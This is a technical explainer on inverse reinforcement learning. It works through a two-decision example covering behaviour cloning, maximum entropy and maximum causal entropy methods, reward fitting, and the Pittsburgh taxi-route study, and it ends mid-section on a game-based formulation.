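# Inverse reinforcement learning in two steps, and the argument that it reduces to direct imitation

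## Policies, rewards and demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it, such as a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm. Researchers can train the system directly on these recordings to act as the expert did in each situation. Alternatively, they can first infer what the expert was trying to achieve, express it as a numerical score called a reward, and then train a system to collect as much reward as possible. Inferring the reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where a designer supplies the reward and the system learns how to behave by trial and error.

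Several authors argue that learning a reward is unnecessary because one can always condense learning a reward and then a policy into learning a policy directly from expert data. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and much of the disagreement depends on what exactly a policy contains and what a reward contains that a policy lacks.

### The decision process

Both approaches describe the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made one after another. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from these parts:

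- a set of states s and a set of actions a;
- a distribution p₀(s) over starting states;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function r, which gives a number for each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards;
- a horizon T, the number of steps, which may be infinite.

"Markov" means that the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, whatever happened earlier. Gleave and Toyer let the reward depend on the next state too, but most authors use the simpler form r(s, a). A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It can be deterministic, with all the probability on one action, or spread the probability over several.

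A problem with two decisions shows how these pieces fit together. An expert first chooses between "short", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and "long", which gives 0 and leads to a second state. In the second state the expert chooses between x, which gives 1, and y, which gives 0, and the episode ends either way. Each action has only one possible outcome, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The temperature β, which sets the weight on randomness against reward, is 1. It matters only when we model the expert as sometimes taking the worse action.

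A trajectory τ is one complete sequence of states and actions, and a recorded trajectory of the expert is a demonstration. Under a policy π its probability is

p(τ) = p₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

The environment contributes the factors p₀ and P, and the policy contributes only the factors π(aₜ|sₜ). The return of a trajectory is its total reward, discounted where γ is below 1:

G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

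The small problem has three possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Rewards along the way | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| short | 1 | 1 |
| long, then x | 0, 1 | 1 |
| long, then y | 0, 0 | 0 |

Two of them tie for the highest return. An expert who cared only about the return could take either one every time or alternate between them, so the rewards alone do not determine how often "short" will appear in the recordings.

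### Values

Reinforcement learning compares policies by their expected return, the average of G(τ) over the trajectories that a policy produces. To choose between actions along the way, one needs the same quantity measured from the middle of an episode. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if one follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if one takes action a in state s first and follows π afterwards. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, give the recursive relations between them, the Bellman equations, which in this notation come to

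Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a), summed over actions a

Suppose somebody makes each of the two decisions by tossing a fair coin. The second state is then worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5. Going long has an action value of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, going short has an action value of 1, and the starting state is worth the average of the two, 0.75.

The immediate reward for "long" is 0, but its action value is 0.5 because the action value includes the rewards expected afterwards. If the same person always picked x in the second state, the action value of "long" would rise to 1 without any reward changing. Action values therefore depend on the rewards, the transitions and later behaviour, whereas r(s, a) describes a single step. A policy that is optimal in the ordinary sense takes, in every state, an action whose value is highest when the best choices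 follow it.

### Entropy and divergence

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a policy in state s it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions a

With natural logarithms, a fair coin toss has entropy log 2, about 0.69, and a choice made with certainty has entropy 0. Gleave and Toyer define the causal entropy of a policy as the sum of the entropies of its decisions over an episode, each weighted by the probability of reaching that decision and by any discount. The coin-tossing policy always reaches the first decision and reaches the second with probability ½, so its causal entropy is 0.69 + ½ · 0.69, or about 1.04.

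The sum leaves out the randomness of the environment, which the entropy of the full trajectory includes. Gleave and Toyer explain that a learner maximising trajectory entropy would favour actions with uncertain, possibly risky outcomes. In the small problem, transitions are certain, so the two measures are equal.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P (this Q is a distribution and has nothing to do with action values):

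KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ)/Q(τ)], summed over trajectories τ

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value can depend on their order. Suppose P is the trajectory distribution of a policy that always goes long and then picks x, and Q is that of the coin-tosser, which produces that trajectory a quarter of the time. Then KL(P‖Q) = log 4, about 1.39, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite because the coin-tosser produces trajectories that the first policy never produces.

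When P and Q come from two policies in the same environment, the factors for the starting state and the transitions cancel inside the logarithm. This leaves a sum over steps of log [π₁(aₜ|sₜ)/π₂(aₜ|sₜ)], averaged over the trajectories of the first policy. Comparing whole trajectories therefore only requires comparing the two policies' action probabilities in the states that the first policy visits.

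### Occupancy measures

One can also describe a policy by counting where it goes. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define the occupancy measure of a policy as

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), with the probabilities taken under π

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted when γ is below 1. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a separate measure for each time step and sums over the steps to compute returns.

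The coin-tosser policy takes "short" in half of all episodes and "long" in the other half. Half of the episodes in which it takes "long" end with x.

| State and action | Expected visits | Reward | Visits × reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start, short | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| start, long | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| second state, x | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| second state, y | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The visits add up to 1.5, the average number of decisions in an episode. The last column adds up to 0.75, the same expected return that the Bellman equations gave. Ho and Ermon use this in general form: the expected return is Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a), so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under any reward function whatever. (They write costs where others write rewards, which only flips the sign.)

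A table of numbers can be an occupancy measure only if the visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. In the example, total visits to the second state (0.25 + 0.25) equal visits to "long" at the start (0.5). These conditions are linear, which makes occupancy measures easier to optimise over than policies.

Dividing the visits to a state-action pair by all visits to that state gives back the policy. For x in the second state this gives 0.25/0.5 = ½, which matches the coin toss. Ho and Ermon cite a theorem that this correspondence is one-to-one, but strictly, it holds only for states that the policy reaches. Somebody who always goes short never visits the second state, so the division becomes 0/0 and the occupancy measure does not determine what this person would do there.

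### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of direct imitation is behaviour cloning. One takes the recorded pairs of state and action as examples and fits a policy to them by supervised learning, just as one would train a classifier on labelled pictures. With n demonstrations, the usual version picks the policy that maximises the log-likelihood of the expert's actions:

maximise Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ), summed over demonstrations i and steps t

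*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) credits the method to Pomerleau (1991) and states it in this form, for a decision process without a reward function. Gammelli and colleagues list other common losses, including squared error and hinge loss. Squared error gives the same objective as the logarithmic loss when the policy is a Gaussian distribution of fixed width around a predicted action. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra present the logarithmic loss as a small change from an indicator loss, which indicates only whether the learner's action differs from the expert's.

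Taking the logarithm of the trajectory formula p(τ) turns the product into a sum, in which only the terms log π(aₜ|sₜ) depend on the policy. Maximising the log-likelihood therefore maximises the probability of the complete recordings, and one can fit the policy without knowing the transition probabilities or running anything in the environment.

Suppose ten demonstrations of the small problem contain "short" four times, "long, then x" four times and "long, then y" twice. Write p for the probability of "short" and q for the probability of x in the second state. The log-likelihood is

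4 log p + 6 log(1 − p) + 4 log q + 2 log(1 − q)

The likelihood is highest at p = 0.4 and q = 2/3, which are the observed frequencies. The calculation does not use a reward. The estimate of q comes only from the six episodes that reached the second state. If all ten had been "short", the data would not constrain q.

With unlimited data, cloning selects the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the expert's trajectories to the learner's. This is because the average negative log-likelihood per episode equals that divergence plus the expert's causal entropy, which the learner cannot change. If the policy class, the set of policies the learner may choose from, contains one that reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, the class is well-specified and the smallest divergence is zero. With limited data the fit is imperfect, and small mistakes can compound as they carry the learner into states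 that the expert never demonstrated.

Besides cloning, a learner can imitate the expert directly by adjusting its policy until its occupancy measure matches the expert's. This requires the learner to act in the environment, or in a simulation or model of it, because how often it visits each state depends on the environment's transitions.

### The inverse problem and the two-step route

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy given a known reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward given observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and gives two uses for the answer: learning a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. The problem as stated has no unique solution. A reward of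 zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Gleave and Toyer note that some of the remaining differences between candidate rewards are harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Other differences do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that never appear in the demonstrations.

Inverse reinforcement learning can be used to train a policy in two steps. The first is to choose a reward class (the set of reward functions under consideration) and a behaviour assumption (how the expert's policy depends on the expert's reward), then search the class for a reward that explains the demonstrations. The second is to train a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. Pieter Abbeel and Ng published an early version in 2004, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is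 driving, where it is hard to specify how a driver should trade off different aims, so they model the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features. Many algorithms interleave the two steps by adjusting the reward a little, retraining the policy on it, and repeating until neither changes.

This heavy computation led Ho and Ermon to question the first step, learning a cost function. A learned cost function explains what the expert did, but the learner still has to work out how to act, often by running reinforcement learning again for every adjustment of the function. Ho and Ermon add that researchers judge many IRL algorithms by the policies they produce. A decade later, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, with unlimited expert data, a widely used form of IRL has the same solutions as a maximum-likelihood fit of the policy. That fit is restricted to policies that some reward in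 the chosen class would produce under the behaviour assumption, so the choice of rewards still limits what the learner can end up doing.

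## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

An observer cannot infer a reward without assuming something about how the expert's behaviour depends on it. If the observer assumes only that the recorded behaviour is optimal, the zero reward fits the recordings, as do many others. A more informative assumption specifies how often an expert with a given reward would take each action, so the observer can look for the reward that best fits the recorded actions.

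Most of the literature assumes either that the expert never takes an inferior action, that it takes inferior actions less often the worse they are, or that it follows a "soft-optimal" policy, which trades some return for randomness. The same recordings can lead to different rewards depending on which assumption is used.

The problem from the previous section can illustrate this with only one unknown, θ. Let "short" and x each give a reward of θ, while "long" and y give 0. The true value of θ is 1, and the observer has to infer it from how often the expert takes each route.

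### Exact optimality

Ng and Russell started from an expert who never errs. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the Bellman equations for rewards that depend only on the state. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, so only the next states matter. The policy π is optimal if, for every state s and every alternative action a,

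Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

where V is the value of the expert's own policy. The zero reward satisfies every one of these inequalities with equality. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell therefore turned the search into an optimisation problem, whose aim is a reward that clearly separates desired policies from undesired ones.

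Suppose the expert in the small problem sometimes goes short and sometimes goes long and picks x. Both routes have a return of θ, so both are optimal for any θ of zero or more, and a reward of 0.01 fits as well as one of 1,000. If one recording of "long, then y" is added, θ must also be zero or less, because only then is picking y optimal. The only value that fits all the recordings is then θ = 0, so a single slip removes everything the other recordings suggested about the expert's preferences.

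Maximum margin planning, a method from 2006, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a clear margin. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object that such a reward may not exist if the expert makes mistakes, which are common in real demonstrations, or if the planner's description of the world leaves out something the expert responds to.

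### Costlier mistakes are rarer

One way to allow for slips is to make the probability of an action depend on its value. Write Q∗(s, a) for the ordinary action value when the best choices follow. The assumption is

π(a|s) = exp(Q∗(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q∗(s, b)/β), summed over actions b

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used this model in 2007. The expert almost always takes the best action when the temperature β is near zero, and chooses nearly at random when β is very high. Every action has a nonzero probability, so no recording can rule out a reward altogether.

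With θ = 1 and β = 1, the expert picks x in the second state with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731. At the start, "short" and "long" both have an ordinary value of 1, so the expert takes each half the time.

The model allows for mistakes in the expert's current choice but calculates each action's value as if the expert would make none later. It gives "long" a value of 1, which is correct only if the expert is certain to pick x afterwards, even though this expert picks y 27% of the time.

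Ziebart and colleagues also object that this model assigns probabilities separately at each junction, so policies with equal expected reward can have different probabilities, and the best policy need not be the most probable one. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, one separate from the start and two that share a first stretch and then fork. A driver who follows the model takes the separate route 50% of the time and each of the others 25% of the time, because of where the fork lies. The percentages change for the drive back from B to A. Likewise, in the small problem, "short" and "long, then x" both return 1, but their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.366.

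### The soft-optimal policy

The remaining assumption gives the expert an explicit reason to randomise. The expert maximises expected return plus β times causal entropy:

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + β H(π(·|sₜ)))], averaged over trajectories of π

One can solve this by starting at the last decision of an episode, where an action is worth only its immediate reward r(a). Define

W = β log Σ exp(r(a)/β), and p(a) = exp((r(a) − W)/β)

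The probabilities p(a) add up to one because of how W is defined. Rearranging the definition of p gives r(a) = W + β log p(a). Substituting this into the expert's objective for the last decision gives

Σ π(a) r(a) + β H(π) = W − β KL(π‖p)

The right-hand side is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy for the last decision is p, and its value is W.

At an earlier decision, the worth of an action also includes what the expert can expect afterwards, but the algebra is the same. Write Q and V, without the star, for the soft action value and the soft state value. Working backwards from the end of the episode gives the soft Bellman equations:

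Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β), summed over actions a

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

These equations replace the maximum over actions in the ordinary equations for an optimal policy with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is a softened maximum. When there is more than one action, the softened maximum exceeds the largest action value, but by at most β times the logarithm of the number of actions, so the excess vanishes as β goes to zero. Gleave and Toyer note that in problems with no final step, applying these equations repeatedly still converges to a single solution as long as γ is below 1.

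Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that for any β above zero there is exactly one soft-optimal policy, and that the values vary smoothly with the reward. Each reward therefore predicts one behaviour, and a small change in the reward changes that behaviour only slightly, so one can fit the reward by improving a guess gradually. Under exact optimality, the predicted action stays the same as the reward changes, then switches abruptly to another.

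### The small problem solved

In the second state, x has a soft action value of 1 and y has one of 0. The soft value of that state is log(e + 1), or 1.313. Of this, 0.731 is expected reward and 0.582 is the entropy of the choice between x and y. "Long" itself pays nothing, so its soft action value is also 1.313, against 1 for "short". The expert goes short with probability

e / (e + e^1.313) = e / (2e + 1) = 0.422

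With θ and β both at 1, the three assumptions lead to these predictions:

| Prediction | Exact optimality | Ordinary values, exp(Q∗/β) | Soft-optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Short" at the start | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.422 |
| x in the second state | 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |

The soft-optimal expert prefers "long" because it leads to another choice, and randomness in that choice increases the objective. The same policy has two other justifications that do not assume the expert enjoys randomness, which may seem a strange motive for a driver or a surgeon.

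Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and the observer knows the expert's average total for each feature. Many policies have the same totals. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most random of them, since any other choice would add a preference that the data do not support. Gleave and Toyer derive the soft Bellman equations by maximising causal entropy subject to the constraint that the feature totals match. Each constraint has a multiplier, which serves as the reward weight for that feature. Game theory also justifies the principle, because the most random distribution minimises the expected logarithmic loss when an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the data.

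Economists arrived at the same equations through dynamic discrete choice, a family of models for people who make a sequence of decisions. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, trace this literature to John Rust's 1987 paper on when to replace a bus engine, a problem that is still the standard test case. In these models the person always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the person sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the average value of the best action is exactly the softened maximum.

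In the small problem, an expert in the second state sees two shocks, one for x and one for y, and chooses the action with the larger total. If the shocks average zero, the expected result is 1.313. "Long" is attractive because it lets the expert wait for more information before choosing. Kang and colleagues show that the two frameworks share the same optimal values and the same policy, so an observer cannot use recordings of states and actions to tell a person who randomises from one who responds to things the observer cannot see.

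### Probabilities of whole trajectories

Ziebart and colleagues did not begin with single decisions in 2008. They looked for a distribution over complete paths, and among all those that match the expert's feature totals they took the one with the highest entropy. This is maximum entropy IRL. With β = 1, as in their paper, the distribution is

p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z

where r(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal returns have equal probabilities, so the three routes from A to B get a third each, wherever the fork lies.

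When each action has only one possible outcome, this distribution is the one that the soft-optimal policy produces. To check this, take β = 1, no discounting and a fixed starting state. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities, so its logarithm is

Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] = r(τ) − V(s₀)

Each intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and only the value of the starting state remains. Therefore Z = exp(V(s₀)). In the small problem, the three exponentiated returns are e, e and 1, so Z = 2e + 1 ≈ 6.437.

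| Trajectory | exp(return) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| short | 2.718 | 0.422 |
| long, then x | 2.718 | 0.422 |
| long, then y | 1 | 0.155 |

The cancellation requires deterministic transitions, so that V(sₜ₊₁) is the value of the only state that can follow. When transitions are random, Q contains an average over possible next states, but the trajectory contains only the one that occurred. For this case, Ziebart and colleagues proposed an approximation that multiplies exp(r(τ)) by the probabilities of the transitions along the trajectory. They justified it by assuming that randomness in the transitions has only a limited effect on behaviour.

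Gleave and Toyer simplify an example from Ziebart's thesis in which that assumption fails badly. A traveller can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends somewhere worth −100. Without discounting, the approximate weights are as follows.

| Trajectory | Weight | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| safe path | e | 2/3 |
| shortcut, lucky | ½ · e | 1/3 |
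| shortcut, unlucky | ½ · e⁻¹⁰⁰ | almost 0 |

No traveller could behave like this, because someone who takes the shortcut a third of the time must end up in the bad state a sixth of the time, whatever their preferences. In effect, the formula lets the traveller choose to be lucky for a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, when the shortcut's true expected return is −49.5. With strong enough discounting, the approximate model even favours the shortcut, because the safe path takes longer to reach the goal.

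The error is easy to locate in the recursion for action values, again with β = 1 and no discounting:

- 2008 approximation: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(V(s′))
- soft Bellman equation: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

The approximation applies a softened maximum to chance outcomes as well as to actions, as if the traveller could choose both. This gives the shortcut a value of 0.31, while the plain average in the soft Bellman equation gives −49.5. With the second value, a soft-optimal traveller takes the shortcut with a probability of about 10⁻²².

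Ziebart fixed this by maximising causal entropy, which leaves out the environment's randomness, instead of the entropy of whole paths. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey) presents the principle for settings where information arrives in sequence. Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), develops it for decision-making, control and games. The resulting method, maximum causal entropy IRL, uses the soft Bellman equations. Gleave and Toyer call it the most popular formulation of IRL.

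### Fitting the reward to the demonstrations

Once a behaviour assumption links rewards to policies, finding the reward becomes a statistical estimation problem. Let θ stand for all the parameters of the reward. The log-likelihood of n demonstrations under the soft-optimal policy is

L(θ) = Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ) = Σᵢ Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ; θ) − V(sₜ; θ)] / β, summed over demonstrations i and steps t

Behaviour cloning maximises the same kind of sum, but inverse reinforcement learning can change the policy only by changing the reward. Researchers don't need to estimate the temperature β separately, because doubling both β and every reward leaves the policy unchanged. They usually set β to 1, so the size of the rewards determines how random the policy is.

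Suppose that the reward is linear, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features, and write f(τ) for the feature totals along a trajectory. If transitions are certain and there is no discounting, the formula for whole trajectories gives

L(θ) = Σᵢ θ · f(τᵢ) − n log Z(θ)

The derivative of θ · f(τᵢ) is f(τᵢ). For the other term, differentiating log Z gives Σ exp(θ · f(τ)) f(τ) / Z, which is the average of f(τ) under the model's own distribution. Dividing by n,

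gradient of L/n = (expert's average feature totals) − (model's expected feature totals)

If the expert drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles should go up. When L is at its maximum, the model's predicted totals match the expert's. Because log Z(θ) is convex, any local maximum of L is also a global maximum, so methods that repeatedly increase L, such as gradient ascent, can find it.

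In the small problem there is one feature, which counts how often the expert takes "short" or x. Its total is 1 for "short", 1 for "long, then x" and 0 for "long, then y". With the true frequencies, the expert's average is 0.422 + 0.422, or 0.845 before rounding the parts. To fit θ, start with a guess of zero and repeat the following steps:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equations backwards from the end. At θ = 0 the second state is worth log 2, the model picks x half the time, and it goes short a third of the time.
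2. Run that policy forwards to find its expected feature total. This comes to ⅓ + ⅔ · ½, or 0.667.
3. Subtract the result from the expert's average. The gap is 0.178.
4. Raise θ by the gap times a chosen step size. With a step size of 4, θ becomes 0.712.

| Round | θ | Model's "short" | Model's x | Model's total | Gap to expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.178 |
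| 2 | 0.712 | 0.401 | 0.671 | 0.803 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.879 | 0.414 | 0.707 | 0.828 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.419 | 0.720 | 0.837 | 0.007 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.422 | 0.731 | 0.845 | 0 |

The loop recovers the true reward, θ = 1. With limited data, its estimate would be near 1. The ten demonstrations from the previous section (four "short", four "long, then x", two "long, then y") have an average total of 0.8. Setting 2e^θ/(2e^θ + 1) equal to 0.8 gives θ = log 2, or 0.693. The estimate depends only on the average total, so five "short" and three "long, then x", instead of four of each, would have produced the same value.

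The inferred reward also depends on whether the behaviour assumption is correct. Suppose the expert follows the model with ordinary values, going short half the time and picking x with probability 0.731. The average total is then 0.866. An observer who wrongly assumes a soft-optimal expert will infer θ = 1.17, and more data will not correct the error. The error is modest in a problem with two decisions. A later section covers people whose behaviour fits none of the three assumptions.

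### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared the assumptions using GPS traces they collected from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the traces to a map of the Pittsburgh area with over 300,000 road segments and described each route by 22 features, which recorded the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted each model on 20% of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The formula for whole trajectories is exact here because each turn leads to a known road. To save time, however, the researchers compared each recorded path only with a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives.

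| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability of a trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Ordinary values, exp(Q∗) | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum entropy model's lead is statistically significant on every measure, but it is small on route prediction. When they kept the costs learned with ordinary values and predicted the lowest-cost route, the overlap was 77.7%, about one point lower than the maximum entropy model's. The difference in log probability is more substantial, since the maximum entropy model gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability that the other model did. The choice between these two assumptions seems to matter little for recommending a single route.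 It matters more for questions such as how likely a driver is to use a particular street.

### The cost of the loop

Economists also had to solve the whole decision problem again in every round. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that Rust's nested fixed point algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL, with the same gradient at each step, when the reward is linear in features.

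This equivalence makes the economists' shortcuts available to machine learning. One, proposed by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller in 1993, estimates the expert's choice frequencies directly from the data, then uses that estimated policy to calculate how much the future is worth under each candidate reward. The future visits used in this calculation do not depend on θ, so the observer can compute them once and reuse them. However, if the estimated frequencies are poor, the calculated values will be poor too. A later method by Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira repeats the procedure with the improved policy each time. According to Sanghvi and colleagues, it usually converges in fewer than ten rounds, and it reaches the nested fixed point solution if the initial estimate is close enough to the truth.

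In the small problem, the observer can infer rewards from how often each action is chosen. Under the soft-optimal policy, the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities equals the difference between their soft action values, divided by β. In the second state, log(0.731/0.269) is 1, so x must be worth 1 more than y. At the start, log(0.422/0.578) is −0.313, so "short" is worth 0.313 less than "long". Since "long" has a value of 1.313, "short" is also worth 1. The calculation works only because the observer already knows that "long" and y give no reward.

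Machine learning researchers have mostly used sampling to estimate the model's expected feature totals. In guided cost learning, which Gleave and Toyer describe, a policy trained by reinforcement learning generates trajectories, and the learner reweights them to form the estimate. The policy needs only a few training steps after each change to the reward, since the reweighting corrects for the remaining mismatch between the policy and the model. The method assumes that transitions are deterministic.

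A neural network can also replace the weighted sum of features. The gradient keeps its form, with the derivative of the reward in place of the features. The argument from matching feature totals and the guarantee against false peaks no longer apply, though Gleave and Toyer say the approach still appears to work well in practice.

### What random transitions change

With random transitions the observer has to know or estimate the transition probabilities, because the soft Bellman equations average over next states. The log-likelihood of a single demonstration also gains a term. With no discounting and a fixed start, β times the log-likelihood, leaving out the constant contribution of the transitions, is

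r(τ) − V(s₀) − Σₜ [V(sₜ₊₁) − Σ P(s′|sₜ, aₜ) V(s′)]

The bracket measures how much better the next state turned out, by chance, than the action's average outcome. It is zero when transitions are deterministic. Otherwise it averages to zero over unlimited data, but usually not over a finite set of demonstrations.

An observer can keep the luck term or drop it. Suppose ten drivers take a turning that leads to a scenic road half the time, and seven of them end up there. The expert total is seven scenic roads, but the expected total under a model that reproduces the drivers' choices perfectly is five. The simple rule of comparing feature totals therefore raises the weight on scenic roads, although nothing the drivers chose supports this. The full likelihood avoids this mistake because it scores only the drivers' actions in the states they reached.

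The full likelihood is harder to maximise. Each soft value is a convex function of the reward, and when transitions are deterministic, all of them except V(s₀) cancel. When transitions are random, they remain in the formula with both signs, so the likelihood may no longer have a single peak. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the fitting problem is then nonconvex in general, and say it is unclear whether anyone can solve it efficiently.

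Dropping the luck term restores convexity for linear rewards. The resulting method, min-max IRL, looks for the reward under which the expert's recorded behaviour comes closest to the best achievable soft value. Its gradient is again the expert's feature totals minus the model's. The methods with and without the luck term agree given unlimited data, and Gleave and Toyer consider it reasonable to ignore the difference when the set of demonstrations is large enough.

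Kang and colleagues fit the soft action values to the expert's choices without estimating the transition probabilities. They assume that the reward of one action in each state is known, and they penalise values that violate the soft Bellman equation for that action. They use the recorded next states in place of a transition model. As with "long" and y in the small problem, some rewards must be fixed in advance.

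### Keeping more than one reward

Maximum likelihood returns a single best reward, even when others fit almost as well. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL returns a probability for every candidate. The observer begins with a prior, the probability of each reward before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations:

p(θ | demonstrations) ∝ p(demonstrations | θ) · p(θ)

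Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before we see the ten demonstrations. Under the assumption of ordinary values, "short" has probability 0.5 in both cases, so the first decision gives no evidence about θ. The evidence comes from the six episodes that reached the second state. Their likelihood is 0.731⁴ · 0.269², or 0.0207, if θ is 1, and 0.5⁶, or 0.0156, if θ is 0, so the probability that θ is 1 rises only from 50% to 57%.

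The Bayesian approach can show when the evidence for a reward is weak, which a single estimate would hide. But it takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to solve the decision problem for each of many candidate rewards. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments, such as small problems with discrete states, while methods based on maximum causal entropy had scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements.

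## Training a policy on the inferred reward, and why people take two steps

Once the observer has inferred a reward, the learner can maximise expected return plus the bonus for randomness, as the expert supposedly did, and should then behave like the expert. If it maximises expected return alone, it may do better than the expert, or much worse if the reward is wrong.

### Soft and greedy optimisation

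Suppose the observer of the small problem has recovered the true reward, θ = 1. Soft optimisation at the expert's temperature gives back the expert's own policy, slips included, with an average return of 0.845. Greedy optimisation sets the temperature to zero. The learner then never picks y, and its return is 1. Other temperatures give other policies from the same reward:

| Temperature in training | "Short" at the start | x in the second state | Average return |
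| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.622 | 0.767 |
| 1 (the expert's) | 0.422 | 0.731 | 0.845 |
| 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| approaching 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

At exactly zero, "short" and "long, then x" tie, so the learner may split its choices between them in any way.

The gain from 0.845 to 1 depends on the expert having picked y by mistake. If the expert valued y for a reason that the reward class cannot express, the greedy learner would remove something the expert wanted. A later section covers how far a learner can surpass its expert in this way.

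The size of θ also makes no difference to greedy optimisation, as long as the estimate is positive. The estimates of 0.693 and 1.17 from the previous section would work as well as the true value. But a wrong sign does serious harm. If only six of ten demonstrations avoid y, the fitted reward is log 0.75, or −0.288, and a greedy learner goes long and picks y every time, for a return of 0. A soft learner with the same estimate still avoids y in 60% of episodes, as the demonstrators did. With this expert, about 6% of sets of ten demonstrations give a negative estimate.

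### Training a policy inside every reward update

In the fitting loop of the previous section, as in many other methods, each update of the reward needs a newly trained policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, describe the process as a game between a policy π and a reward f:

minimise over π, maximise over f: J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

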